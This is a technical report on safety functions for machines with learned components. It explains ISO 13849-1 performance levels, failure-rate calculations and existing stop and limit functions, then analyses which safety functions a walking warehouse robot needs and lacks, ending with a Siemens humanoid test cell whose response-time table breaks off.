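# Missing safety functions for AI-enabled machines

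## What a safety function is and which ones machinery standards already define

A safety function is a reaction of a machine's control system whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. For example, a robot arm stops when somebody opens the gate of its cell, and a saw cannot restart until the operator presses a reset button. Engineers have specified, calculated and certified such functions for decades, and international standards describe several dozen of them.

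Those standards developed around machines that follow written programs. Manufacturers now also build machines with learned components, parts of the control system whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, a mobile robot may recognise people with a trained camera system, or a two-legged robot may balance with a trained controller. Some of these machines need safety functions for which no published standard gives a definition, a performance requirement or a test. In this report, these are called missing functions, and the catalogue of existing functions is the baseline for finding them.

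### The five parts of a safety function

ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, sets the order in which machine designers reduce risk. They first design hazards out, for example by rounding off a sharp edge. They then add protective devices against the hazards that remain, and use warnings and instructions only for what is left after that. Safety functions belong to the protective devices. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, a handbook from the German statutory accident insurance, explain how to specify safety functions under ISO 13849-1, the most widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. They list many things a designer must write down, five of which define the function: its trigger, its reaction, the safe state that the machine must reach and hold, the response time, and the reliability.

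One example is a hydraulic press that an operator loads by hand, with a light curtain (a row of light beams between a transmitter and a receiver) across the opening. The trigger is the interruption of a beam while the press is closing. In reaction, the control system shuts off the hydraulic pressure that drives the ram. In the safe state, the ram is at rest and cannot start closing again until someone has cleared the opening and pressed reset. The response time runs from the interruption of the beam to when the ram stops, so it includes the curtain's electronics, the controller and the mechanical run-down. The reliability requirement limits how often the whole chain may fail dangerously.

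The response time also decides where the curtain has to stand. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, set out the formula from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards:

S = K × T + C

The minimum distance from the light curtain to the hazard is S = K × T + C, where T is the total stopping time. K is a fixed approach speed, 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. C equals 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If the press takes 250 ms to stop and the curtain detects objects of 14 mm, the distance is 2,000 × 0.25 + 0 = 500 mm. A curtain with d = 30 mm needs another 128 mm, because fingers can reach further through it before they break a beam. If wear adds 50 ms to the stopping time, the curtain should stand 100 mm further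 back.

Hauke and colleagues work through a machine similar to this press, a guillotine that clamps and cuts stacks of paper. It needs six safety functions. One of them keeps the operator's hands on two buttons during the cut. If the operator releases either button, the clamp and the blade must stop and return to their top position, and the permitted response time is 250 ms. Springs drive the return, so it also happens when the power fails. A machine that becomes safe when its power is removed is called fail-passive. A light curtain guards against a second person reaching in, and its stop takes priority over the two-hand control. The specification also covers the restart, which requires the operator to release both buttons and press them again together. Hauke and colleagues stress this level of detail because a mistake in the specification, such as a wrong response time, creates a hazard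 even if the hardware meets the specification exactly.

### How reliable the function has to be

Machine builders rate reliability on two scales. ISO 13849-1 has performance levels from PL a, the weakest, to PL e. IEC 62061, whose current German edition is DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2025), has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3. (Other industries also use SIL 4, for flight controls for example, but the machinery standards assume that no machine carries a risk of that order.)

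Under ISO 13849-1 the designer finds the required level with a decision tree, the risk graph, which asks about the hazard as it would be without the safety function:

- **Severity.** S1 is an injury that normally heals, S2 one that normally does not, including death. A rule of thumb puts the border at two days off work.
- **Exposure.** F2 applies if someone reaches into the danger zone more often than once every 15 minutes, or spends more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise F1 applies.
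- **Avoidability.** P1 means that a person can escape the hazard under certain conditions, P2 that escape is hardly possible.

For a severe injury, the combinations F1/P1, F1/P2, F2/P1 and F2/P2 lead to PL c, d, d and e, respectively. For a slight injury, they lead to PL a, b, b and c. IEC 62061 uses similar factors, but the designer adds points for exposure, avoidability and the probability of a hazardous event, then reads the SIL from a matrix of that sum against severity.

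Avoidability used to be the most subjective of these judgements, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 added a scoring aid for it. The designer rates the user's training, the time and room available to escape, how easily a person can perceive the hazard, and the complexity of the work. If a part moves faster than 1,000 mm/s or reaches the person in less than a second, that alone gives P2. The press in the example scores S2, F2 and P2, so it needs PL e.

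The required level may drop by one step only if the designer can document that a hazardous event is improbable. Hauke and colleagues show how easily this judgment goes wrong. Paper guillotines have few accidents, but the machines with that record already have PL e functions, so the record does not show whether the lower PL d would have been enough.

### From components to a failure rate

Whether a design reaches the required level depends largely on its PFHD, the average frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function per hour (called PFH in the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1). Four hardware properties determine PFHD.

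The category describes the structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the function, but category 1 uses well-tried components to make such a fault less likely. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests. In category 3, a single fault does not disable the function, and in category 4 the function also still works when undetected faults accumulate.

The mean time to dangerous failure, MTTFD, measures how reliable the parts in each channel are. Designers calculate it from a failure rate for electronics. For parts that wear out by switching, such as contactors (heavy-duty electrically operated switches), they use the number of cycles the part survives and the number of cycles per year, so the same part has a lower MTTFD in a machine that switches it more often. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the control system detects itself. Common-cause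 failure occurs when one event, such as overheating, disables both channels at once. Designers score their measures against it on a checklist and need at least 65 of 100 points.

Without tests, the PFHD of a single channel is the reciprocal of its MTTFD. ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD of such a channel at 100 years, or 876,000 hours, so its PFHD is at least 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which corresponds to PL c. A higher PL requires tests or a second channel. With two channels, the function fails only if the second channel fails before the control system detects the failure of the first, or if a common cause disables both. Good diagnostics make the first case rare but do not prevent common-cause failures. If a tenth of all dangerous failures affect both channels, which is the cautious assumption in the IEC 62061 calculation that Ding and colleagues describe, two channels with an MTTFD of 100 years each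 have a PFHD of at least 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly too high for PL e.

| Performance level | PFHD per hour | Mean interval between dangerous failures at the upper limit | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3 |

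A good PFHD is necessary but not sufficient for a performance level. Software errors and wrong dimensioning originate in the design, and no failure rate captures them, so the standard adds requirements for the development process, the software and the final validation. The scale also applies only to functions with frequent or continuous demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. For functions that act at most once a year, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 uses a different measure, the probability that the function fails when needed.

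### A worked example: the emergency stop

Ding and colleagues at Siemens reproduce a reference calculation from one of the company's application examples. In that example, an operator presses an emergency-stop button, a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal, and two contactors disconnect the motor from its supply.

Detection covers the button, which sends its signal over two channels. The controller's input module finds at least 99% of the dangerous failures by comparing the channels. The PFHD of the detection part is 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

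Evaluation covers the controller. Its processor, including the safety protocol for data transmission, contributes 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the input module 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ and the output module 2.00 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Reaction covers the two contactors. Either can cut the power on its own, and the controller monitors whether both open. Their PFHD is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If any of these parts fails dangerously, the whole function fails, so the frequencies add up:

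0.906 × 10⁻⁹ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

That is one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years, or about one a year among 15,500 such machines. The result is slightly below the PL e band in the table, but PL e is the highest level, so the function has PL e. The controller accounts for two thirds of the total and the contactors for a fifth.

The same hardware gets different PFHD values under IEC 62061 because the standard models part failures differently. Detection falls to 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the contactors rise fivefold to 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ and SIL 3. A PFHD is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, and the levels are wide enough to allow for that.

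The sum also depends on which components the designer includes in the function. In an example from Hauke and colleagues, opening a gate stops five drives, but only two of them can hurt a person standing at that gate, so only those two belong in the calculation. Counting all five could make an adequate design appear inadequate. For a plant with 20 emergency-stop buttons and 50 drives, Hauke and colleagues recommend doing the calculation for the worst position where a person could stand, which in their example involves one button, the controller and three drives.

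The total can't be calculated unless every part of the chain has a figure. The contactors can have one because cutting the power makes this machine safe, which isn't true of a robot that falls over when it loses power.

### The existing catalogue

**Stops.** ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the third edition of the industrial robot safety standard ISO 10218-1, has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. A safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically, while a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The emergency stop is a backup for when other measures fail or someone bypasses them, and it needs at least performance level (PL) c.

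IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by whether and when the power is cut. In stop category 0, the control system cuts the power at once. In category 1, it brakes the machine to a standstill and then cuts the power. In category 2, it brakes the machine to a standstill and leaves the power on. These stop categories are unrelated to categories B to 4, which describe the structure of a control system.

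A machine that has stopped must not start again just because the light curtain is clear. A start interlock holds it until someone operates a manual reset. This matters most where a person can walk through the curtain and stand undetected behind it. Hauke and colleagues list several related functions from ISO 13849-1. Muting briefly suspends a safeguard, for example to let a pallet through. Enabling switches and hold-to-run buttons permit movement only while a person inside the danger zone keeps pressing them. Mode selection determines which safety functions are active. A release function frees a trapped person, for example by driving two rollers apart.

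**Limits on speed, axis and space.** ISO 10218-1 covers monitoring of speed limits and standstill. Mechanical stops, switches or software can restrict how far each axis travels, and dynamic limiting changes the permitted space during operation. Every safety distance depends on the robot stopping as quickly as the designer calculated, so other functions limit its stopping time and stopping distance.

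Robots that work close to people can use speed and separation monitoring, which slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before the gap becomes shorter than its braking distance. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure. The limits for different parts of the body come from biomechanical studies and first appeared in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066.

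IEC 61800-5-2 defines functions that a motor drive can carry out itself, so the machine builder doesn't have to develop them. A designer can combine these functions with other components. For example, a light curtain, a safety controller and the drive function SS1 together form a category 1 protective stop.

| Purpose | Functions in IEC 61800-5-2 |
|---|---|
| Stop | Safe torque off (STO, stop category 0); safe stop 1 (SS1, category 1); safe stop 2 (SS2, category 2) |
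| Hold | Safe operating stop (SOS), in which the powered motor resists outside forces; safe brake control (SBC) |
| Stay below a limit | Acceleration (SLA), speed (SLS), torque (SLT), position (SLP), motor temperature (SMT) |
| Stay within a range | Acceleration (SAR), speed (SSR), torque (STR) |
| Restrict movement | One direction only (SDI); one set increment, then stop (SLI) |
| Report a state | Position within a range (SCA); speed below a value (SSM) |

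The abbreviation SSM has two meanings that readers of specifications can confuse. It stands for safe speed monitor in a drive's data sheet, where the function only provides a signal, and for speed and separation monitoring in a robot standard.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers personnel detection. A sensor on the truck, usually a laser scanner, monitors the path ahead and stops the truck before it reaches a person. The protected zone moves with the truck, but its size follows from speed and braking distance, which the manufacturer can measure.

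### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added

According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision of the 2011 edition took nearly eight years and spelled out functional safety requirements that had only been implied. The standard now has a binding annex on safety functions. It defines two robot classes with different functional safety requirements, and a test that measures the maximum force of a robot in the lower class, Class I. The committee also added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, and incorporated the rules on working close to people from ISO/TS 15066. Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, gained guidance on loading by hand and on grippers and other tools.

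The committee also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard, because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife.

The new edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, covers only workplaces without public access, where the people near the robot are working adults. Its definition of an industrial robot includes arms on a mobile platform, but its scope excludes hazards from the platform's own movement. On that reading, the standard can cover the arms of a two-legged warehouse robot but not its walking.

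### Faults, insufficiencies and shared assumptions

The methods described so far deal with faults, such as a welded contact, a broken wire or a programming error. A machine can also be dangerous without a fault. A camera system may work as its developers built it and still overlook a person who crouches in poor light. This is a functional insufficiency, meaning that the component works but is not good enough for the situation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, as the complement to failure-focused methods because it addresses systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

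As a rough example, suppose the hardware of a person detector has a PFHD of 10⁻⁸, well below the upper limit for PL e, but its recognition software misses one person in a thousand. If ten people an hour walk towards the machine, the detector misses someone every hundred hours on average. The PFHD does not include these misses, although their rate is 100,000 times the upper limit for PL e.

Conventional sensors have insufficiencies too, but the designer knows them in advance. A light curtain cannot detect a wire, and it cannot stop fragments that fly out of the machine, so Hauke and colleagues call for a solid guard where that can happen. A curtain's data sheet gives the size of the smallest object it detects, and the term C in the distance formula converts that size into extra distance. No data sheet for a trained camera system gives a comparable figure that holds in all lighting and for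 all postures.

The catalogue works partly because the machines it covers have known tasks. The risk assessment begins with the intended use and the operating modes (the paper guillotine has four), and the safety functions follow from these. The National Academies likewise says that safety cases in general succeed only when the system runs in environments similar to those its designers considered. The risk assessment for a robot that accepts new tasks after delivery cannot start from a complete list of hazards.

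The designer also knows where the hazard zone is. A light curtain protects a place, and the safety distance runs from the curtain to a danger point that the designer can mark on a plan. Ding and colleagues put a walking robot behind a light curtain and had to restrict its waypoints and speed, because the robot could otherwise walk towards the curtain while a person approached from the other side.

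The behaviour of the machine is fixed at design time. The manufacturer measures the stopping time and validates the functions before shipping the machine, and after that only wear should change how it behaves. Because wear can lengthen the stopping time, the guillotine has to monitor its own overrun and shut down if the blade takes too long to stop. If a software update replaces a trained controller, the stopping time may change suddenly, so the old measurement is no longer evidence of how long the machine takes to stop.

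Finally, the machine is safe once it has stopped. This is a weaker condition than being safe without power, since stop category 2 and the drive function SOS (safe operating stop) keep a motor energised at standstill. Both normally have a fallback. If a robot arm starts to sag during SOS, the drive cuts the torque and a mechanical brake holds the arm in place without further energy or computation.

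## How to find the safety functions a given machine needs and lacks

A designer who starts from the catalogue of existing safety functions finds only functions that somebody has already defined. To find the missing ones, the designer should work out what the machine needs first and open the catalogue afterwards. This takes six steps:

1. Fix the machine's limits: its tasks, its surroundings, the people near it and the misuse that the designer can foresee.
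2. List the hazards within those limits, including hazards that arise without a fault.
3. List what a human driver or operator used to do unasked: look out, judge, hold back, stop.
4. Turn each hazard and each human duty into a needed function, and specify its five parts.
5. Match each needed function against the published standards.
6. Classify every mismatch.

Most of this is ordinary risk assessment under ISO 12100, but the list of human duties is unusual. Someone assessing a forklift's risks can rely on the driver to notice a colleague kneeling behind a pallet, without writing that down. When a learned controller replaces the driver, nothing performs this duty unless the designer assigns it to a function.

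Each mismatch falls into one of three classes, which leave the designer with different work:

- **Unnamed.** No standard names the function. The designer has to define it and persuade an assessor that the definition is right.
- **Untested.** A standard names the function but has no performance requirement or test that fits the machine. The designer can borrow the definition but has to devise the measurement and the pass mark.
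- **Law only.** A law requires the function and no standard describes how to comply. The designer cannot leave it out, even if the risk assessment gives it little weight. A function that a law requires belongs here even if no standard names it.

### A walking robot in a warehouse

The example is a two-legged robot that carries boxes. It is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, the average for current humanoids according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). A study group at IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, produced the report.

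The robot carries boxes of up to 15 kg from shelves to a conveyor and walks at up to 1 m/s, in aisles it shares with trained staff. A trained controller keeps it balanced, and a trained camera system finds people and boxes. The robot accepts new tasks as written instructions. One supervisor watches ten such robots from a control room. The manufacturer sends new versions of the controller over the network. The floor is flat and dry, the light is good, and the public has no access.

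Prather and Keller propose scales on which a designer could record such limits. They grade all robots by what they can do and decline to define "humanoid". For locomotion, level 0 is a robot bolted to the floor, and level 3 is one that balances by taking steps, like the example. Another scale grades what happens after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0 the power goes off, at level 2 the robot curls up, and at level 4 it always moves so that it would not hit anyone if it collapsed. The scale for learning fits the example less well, because it has no clear place for a robot whose planning and balance are both learned and then frozen at delivery. It has a level for learned planning on top of conventional control, and higher levels for systems that keep learning in operation.

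The hazards include collisions while walking, a dropped box, fingers caught in an arm joint, and a battery fire. Functional insufficiencies add others, such as the camera system failing to detect a kneeling person. The most characteristic hazard is the robot falling over. If it tips like a uniform rod, its head hits the floor at almost 7 m/s, which is too fast for the hazard to count as avoidable. Because the injury may be permanent and staff are nearby all day, the risk graph gives PL e for a function that prevents such a fall. According to Prather and Keller, ISO 10218 typically requires PL d, one level lower, for the most critical functions of industrial robots.

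### What a human carrier does unasked

**Looking out.** Someone carrying a large box leans to one side to see past it. A box can also block the robot's cameras, so the robot needs to detect people in any posture, including those behind the box it is carrying.

**Judging.** A worker notices a puddle, a failed lamp or a box that is heavier than its label states. A robot needs one function that recognises conditions outside its design limits, and another that reacts when a load leaves it too little margin of balance. A worker who returns after a knee injury tests the leg before lifting anything. Similarly, a robot with a new controller needs a function that keeps it disabled until somebody has checked the new version. Without that function, it starts walking at full speed.

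**Holding back.** Staff wait before squeezing past a colleague on a ladder, and they ignore a joking request to throw a box down from the top shelf. The robot needs to keep its distance and refuse tasks that nobody has assessed.

A worker stops when somebody shouts, and a worker who stumbles can usually avoid falling on a colleague. The robot needs safety functions that stop it without making it fall, direct any fall away from people, and let a supervisor in another room stop it.

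The five parts show how much each of these needs leaves open. As an example, take the function that stops the robot when a person approaches:

- **Trigger:** a person comes closer than a set distance.
- **Reaction:** the robot finishes its step, puts both feet on the floor and takes no further step.
- **Safe state:** it stands with its arms and the box still. This is an active safe state, which lasts only while the controller keeps working.
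- **Response time:** one second, as an assumption.
- **Reliability:** PL e.

In that second a person covers 1.6 m and the robot up to 1 m. The person should also end up beyond the robot's reach if it falls. As an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, here 1.63 m. The required distance is then 1.6 + 1.0 + 1.63, or about 4.2 m, before any allowance for sensor error or a box held out in front. Many warehouse aisles are narrower than that, so the robot would stop whenever someone walked past. The designer can find this conflict by calculation and then choose between slower walking, separate aisles and a shorter robot.

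### The same duties on mines, farms and building sites

Most of these needs also apply to machines without legs. The driver of a mining truck looks for people, notices when dust hides the road, stays on the assigned route and stops when the dispatcher calls. A driverless truck therefore needs functions that detect people, recognise unfamiliar conditions, check changed software, limit its tasks and let people supervise it remotely. It needs few of the balance functions, because it stays where it is with its brakes on. An excavator on a slope still needs them, because it can tip over.

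Other machines need safety functions that the warehouse robot does not. For example, a tractor driver with a raised implement looks up for power lines. INRS (2025), the French institute for occupational safety, points out that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a requirement on contact with overhead lines. The regulation also has new requirements for all autonomous mobile machines. Designers cannot replace the list of duties with the autonomy levels used for cars. INRS considers those levels hard to transfer because machines fall under different laws and therefore different design rules.

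Mining and farm machines have their own ISO standards for autonomous operation, ISO 17757 and ISO 18497 respectively. A designer would have to compare the needed safety functions with those standards, which may close some of the gaps. So although many machines need the same functions, the size of each gap depends on the sector.

### Matching against the published standards

A designer should check a standard's scope before its content, and scope alone rules out most standards for the warehouse robot. BSI's proposal for a new standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, reviews the three closest existing standards. ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of the robot's own travel. ISO 13482, on personal care robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

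Prather and Keller found one published standard, the US R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, whose scope does not exclude such a robot. It requires stable operation during travel, but its methods for checking stability cover only a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base.

Some functions in the catalogue, including the emergency-stop button, the manual reset and the restart interlock, work as they do on any machine, at least until the stop command reaches the robot. Others look similar but do not help. For example, the drive function SOS cannot keep a humanoid upright because, as Prather and Keller point out, the robot can topple even with every joint locked. They also warn against picking individual clauses from standards. A borrowed definition can be a starting point for a specification, but it does not provide the rest of the standard's protection.

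Even a standard that covered the robot would need more than performance levels, because the robot may fall without a fault. Whether it recovers from a push depends on how hard the push is and whether both feet are on the ground. Prather and Keller therefore want standards to measure success rates in tests as well. They sketch six tests: standing under pushes, walking on uneven ground, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall, and physical contact with a person. In the load-carrying test, testers would vary the load's weight, size and centre of mass, and record the largest payload, the stability margin and how often the robot falls.

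These are outlines without pass marks. Prather and Keller concede that tasks and disturbances combine in more ways than anyone can write tests for, and that nobody has proved that robots which do well in such tests also do well at work.

### Where the ISO drafts stand

Four ISO drafts could change the result of the matching.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, fits the example best. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. The related *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* covers those that stay upright without it. *Robotics — Safety requirements* collects what service and industrial robots have in common. The revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is the furthest along and extends the standard from personal to commercial use.

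| Draft | Stage in June 2026 | Exclusions that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, in consultation | Places open to the public; robots that an operator steers the whole time; hazards from freezers and dangerous loads |
| ISO 26058-1 | Working draft | Actively balancing robots; driverless trucks; farm, forestry, earth-moving and mining machines |
| ISO 25874 | Working draft | Robots covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482; lifting or transporting people |
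| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft, in approval | Industrial and medical uses |

The limits set at the start determine whether the example robot is within the scope of ISO 25785-1. It would be out of scope if it moved to a shop floor with customers. It would still be in scope in a frozen-food warehouse, but the draft would not cover the hazards of the cold. ISO has also left the integration of these robots into a workplace to a Part 2 that it will develop separately, so the draft does not deal with how aisles, shelves and work routines affect the risk.

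Work on the humanoid standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, which takes part in the working group. That suggests publication around the middle of 2028. DIN lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026. These dates could slip. ISO registered the final draft of its revised ISO 13482 for formal approval in July 2025, but the revision was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's guide. None of the five ISO texts that the guide reviewed had been published.

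Buyers can easily mistake ISO 26058-1 and ISO 25785-1, which are still drafts, for finished standards. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) describes both as new standards that "have been developed". A supplier who advertises compliance with either can only mean compliance with a draft. The same article mentions a US technical report, TR R15.108, on the problems of robots that balance on two legs, four legs or wheels.

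The draft of ISO 13482 best shows how a standard might treat the missing functions. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics* (2024) has clauses on stability control, on sensing objects and the travel surface, and on autonomous decisions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the revision sets no limits and proposes no test methods. This seems too sweeping, because the 2024 draft has a binding 17-page annex on the performance of safety functions. But the objection looks plausible for balance control, because the clause on stability control shares a page with three other clauses, and the worked examples of evaluation methods concern braking distance and boarding lifts. If the final text keeps this structure, the standard would name balance control for service robots as a safety function but provide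 no way to test it.

China is planning its own standards. In August 2026 its industry ministry, MIIT, proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December MIIT invited comments on nine planned mandatory standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that mechanical safety and ethical design are also on the list. MIIT is still consulting on whether to start these projects, so designers have no finished requirements to work with yet.

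### How published gap analyses looked for gaps

Three published analyses searched in different ways, and each method finds some gaps and misses others.

The IEEE group relied on the judgement of international experts, whose 18 months of work Prather describes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. For its chapter on interaction, the group collected 50 survey replies from specialists and laypeople, and drew on interviews with 12 non-engineers in the United States. Such small samples cannot show how common an opinion is, but they can reveal needs that engineers overlook. One problem was that a person can only press the emergency-stop button on the robot's body by approaching a machine that may be about to fall. The most common response about appearance was that people overestimate humanoids because of their human-like shape; designers should therefore expect staff to stand too close.

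The group also rated nine use cases, from warehousing to childcare. For warehouses, its table lists crowded aisles and the ergonomics of load handling as the top risks, and proposes extending ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066. The accompanying text calls most of the risks manageable with existing standards, but the stability chapter of the same report concludes that those standards cannot be applied directly to humanoids. The stability chapter is the better guide because it compares the standards' scopes and requirements with what a balancing robot does, and readers can check that comparison. The use-case table gives no method for its ratings, and its warehouse row does not mention falls.

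Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, including collision avoidance, compliant mechanisms and control that copes with hardware failures and falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social questions. Sárosi also found that safety standards are lagging behind the technology. A literature review shows where researchers are active, which differs from what a machine lacks. For example, falls have attracted a lot of research but still have no standard test.

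Ding and colleagues located a gap by building a conventional safety chain around a small humanoid robot and following the stop command through it. Established methods give a failure rate for each part of the chain up to and including the safety controller. On the robot, ordinary software on a computer without a safety rating then receives the command and passes it to the balancing controller, for which no failure rate exists. This method locates the gap precisely, but only for the function the team chose to build, so it would not reveal that a task limit is missing.

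### The robot's missing functions

The table shows the result for the warehouse robot in December 2026. A function counts as named if any published standard describes it, even if that standard doesn't cover this robot.

ISO 3691-4 defines personnel detection for trucks, but Prather and Keller note that standards set no target success rate for recognising people nearby, so this function is untested.

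The entries named only in law apply in the EU, and these functions may be unnamed elsewhere. The Machinery Regulation requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. It also requires control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether a controller that stopped learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. If it does not, the task limit is unnamed for such controllers in the EU too.

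| Needed function | Nearest existing function | Class of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and remain standing | Category 2 protective stop with safe operating stop (SOS) | Unnamed |
| Fall away from people after losing balance | Safe brake control (SBC) | Unnamed |
| Stop or put the box down when the margin of balance gets too small | Stable travel under R15.08-1 | Untested |
| Detect people in any posture, including behind the carried box | Personnel detection under ISO 3691-4 | Untested |
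| Keep people outside the area where the robot could land | Speed and separation monitoring | Untested |
| Stop work in conditions outside the design limits | Range monitoring in drives, for example of speed or torque | Unnamed |
| Stay disabled after a change of controller until somebody has checked it | Start interlock with manual reset | Unnamed |
| Refuse tasks outside the permitted set | Axis and space limiting | Law only |
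| Let a remote supervisor bring the robot to a safe state | Emergency stop | Law only |

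## Stopping a machine that is dangerous without power

On a press or a fixed robot arm, cutting the power is usually the most reliable safety reaction. It needs no computation, and springs or brakes keep the machine still while the power is off. But a walking robot that loses power falls over. Prather and Keller warn that a falling machine of more than 60 kg can trap whatever is underneath it, including a toddler or an elderly person.

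The robot therefore has to stop and remain standing, which is an active safe state. The motors, the sensors, the battery and the trained balancing controller must all keep working while anyone is nearby. If a worker presses the emergency stop because the robot is staggering, the command goes to the same controller that is failing to keep it upright. Ding and colleagues list other ways balance can fail during or after a stop: a software fault, a lost sensor signal, a motor at its torque limit, or a push too strong to recover from.

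### How hard a walking robot can brake

Harder braking makes a press safer, as long as the press can withstand it. A walking robot, however, may reach the person if it brakes too gently or tip over if it brakes too hard. Ding and colleagues conclude that the stop should be as short as possible without braking harder than the balance controller can recover from.

A simple model of walking, which treats the robot as an inverted pendulum of constant height, shows where that limit comes from. To come to rest, the robot needs a foot at the capture point, which lies at

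x + v × √(h/g)

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, v its forward speed, h its height above the floor and g the gravitational acceleration. With h = 0.9 m, the square root is about 0.3 s, so at 1 m/s the capture point is 30 cm in front of the centre of mass. If the toes reach only 15 cm in front of the centre of mass, the robot can stop without another step only below 0.5 m/s. At higher speeds it has to put a foot further forward first, and if that foot has just left the ground, no controller can eliminate the time needed to complete the step. The shortest possible stopping time therefore depends on when in the step the command arrives.

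Prather and Keller list the capture point as one measure that a future standard could use. They caution that most such measures describe only the present moment, while stopping safely requires predicting the next few movements. Those movements can also be hazardous, since a humanoid may have to swing an arm or take a step to stay upright, and most safety standards do not allow a stop to create new hazards.

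A specification of the missing function could look like this:

| Part | Requirement | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Light curtain, emergency stop, lost communication, or a warning that the robot will soon be unable to stop safely | How early the warning has to come |
| Reaction | The shortest stop from which the balance controller can recover, in any phase of the step and with any permitted load | A standard way to find that limit |
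| Safe state | Both feet on the floor, no further steps, arms still, until someone resets the robot | What happens when the battery runs low |
| Response time | The longest time across all phases of the step | How many stops to measure |
| Reliability | A PFHD for the hardware, and a minimum success rate per stop under stated conditions | Both values |

The success rate is needed because a robot can fall while all its hardware works.

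### The Siemens test cell

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues reported their progress in applying conventional safety engineering to a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. A Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, walks between two stations along a conveyor and moves a one-inch cube. The conveyor blocks most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side.

If a person or the robot breaks a beam, or someone presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks messages. A watchdog timer also triggers a stop if no valid message arrives in time. Software on the robot's computer receives the command and passes it to the balancing controller. The robot then stands still until an operator acknowledges the stop on a screen.

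The components up to and including the safety controller are certified. After that, this cell relies on the robot's unrated computer and proprietary balancing controller instead of the two contactors in a conventional emergency stop. Without a PFHD for these, the function as a whole has no PL, and Ding and colleagues do not claim one. They also gave the robot an obstacle stop based on a laser scanner, but excluded it from the safety argument because its reliability is also unknown.

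The light curtain also limits the certified part. Ding and colleagues aim for PL e, but they use a deTec2 Core, and its manufacturer, SICK, rates a curtain of this series at only PL c. The curtain's PFHD of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would be low enough for PL e, but its category 2 structure rules that level out. Stops triggered by the curtain could therefore reach PL c at most, even if the robot never failed. The designer can fix this by using a curtain rated PL e.

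The response time is the sum of six steps:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the interruption | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio link transmits the command | 30–39 ms; watchdog limit 192 ms | Configuration and measurement |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
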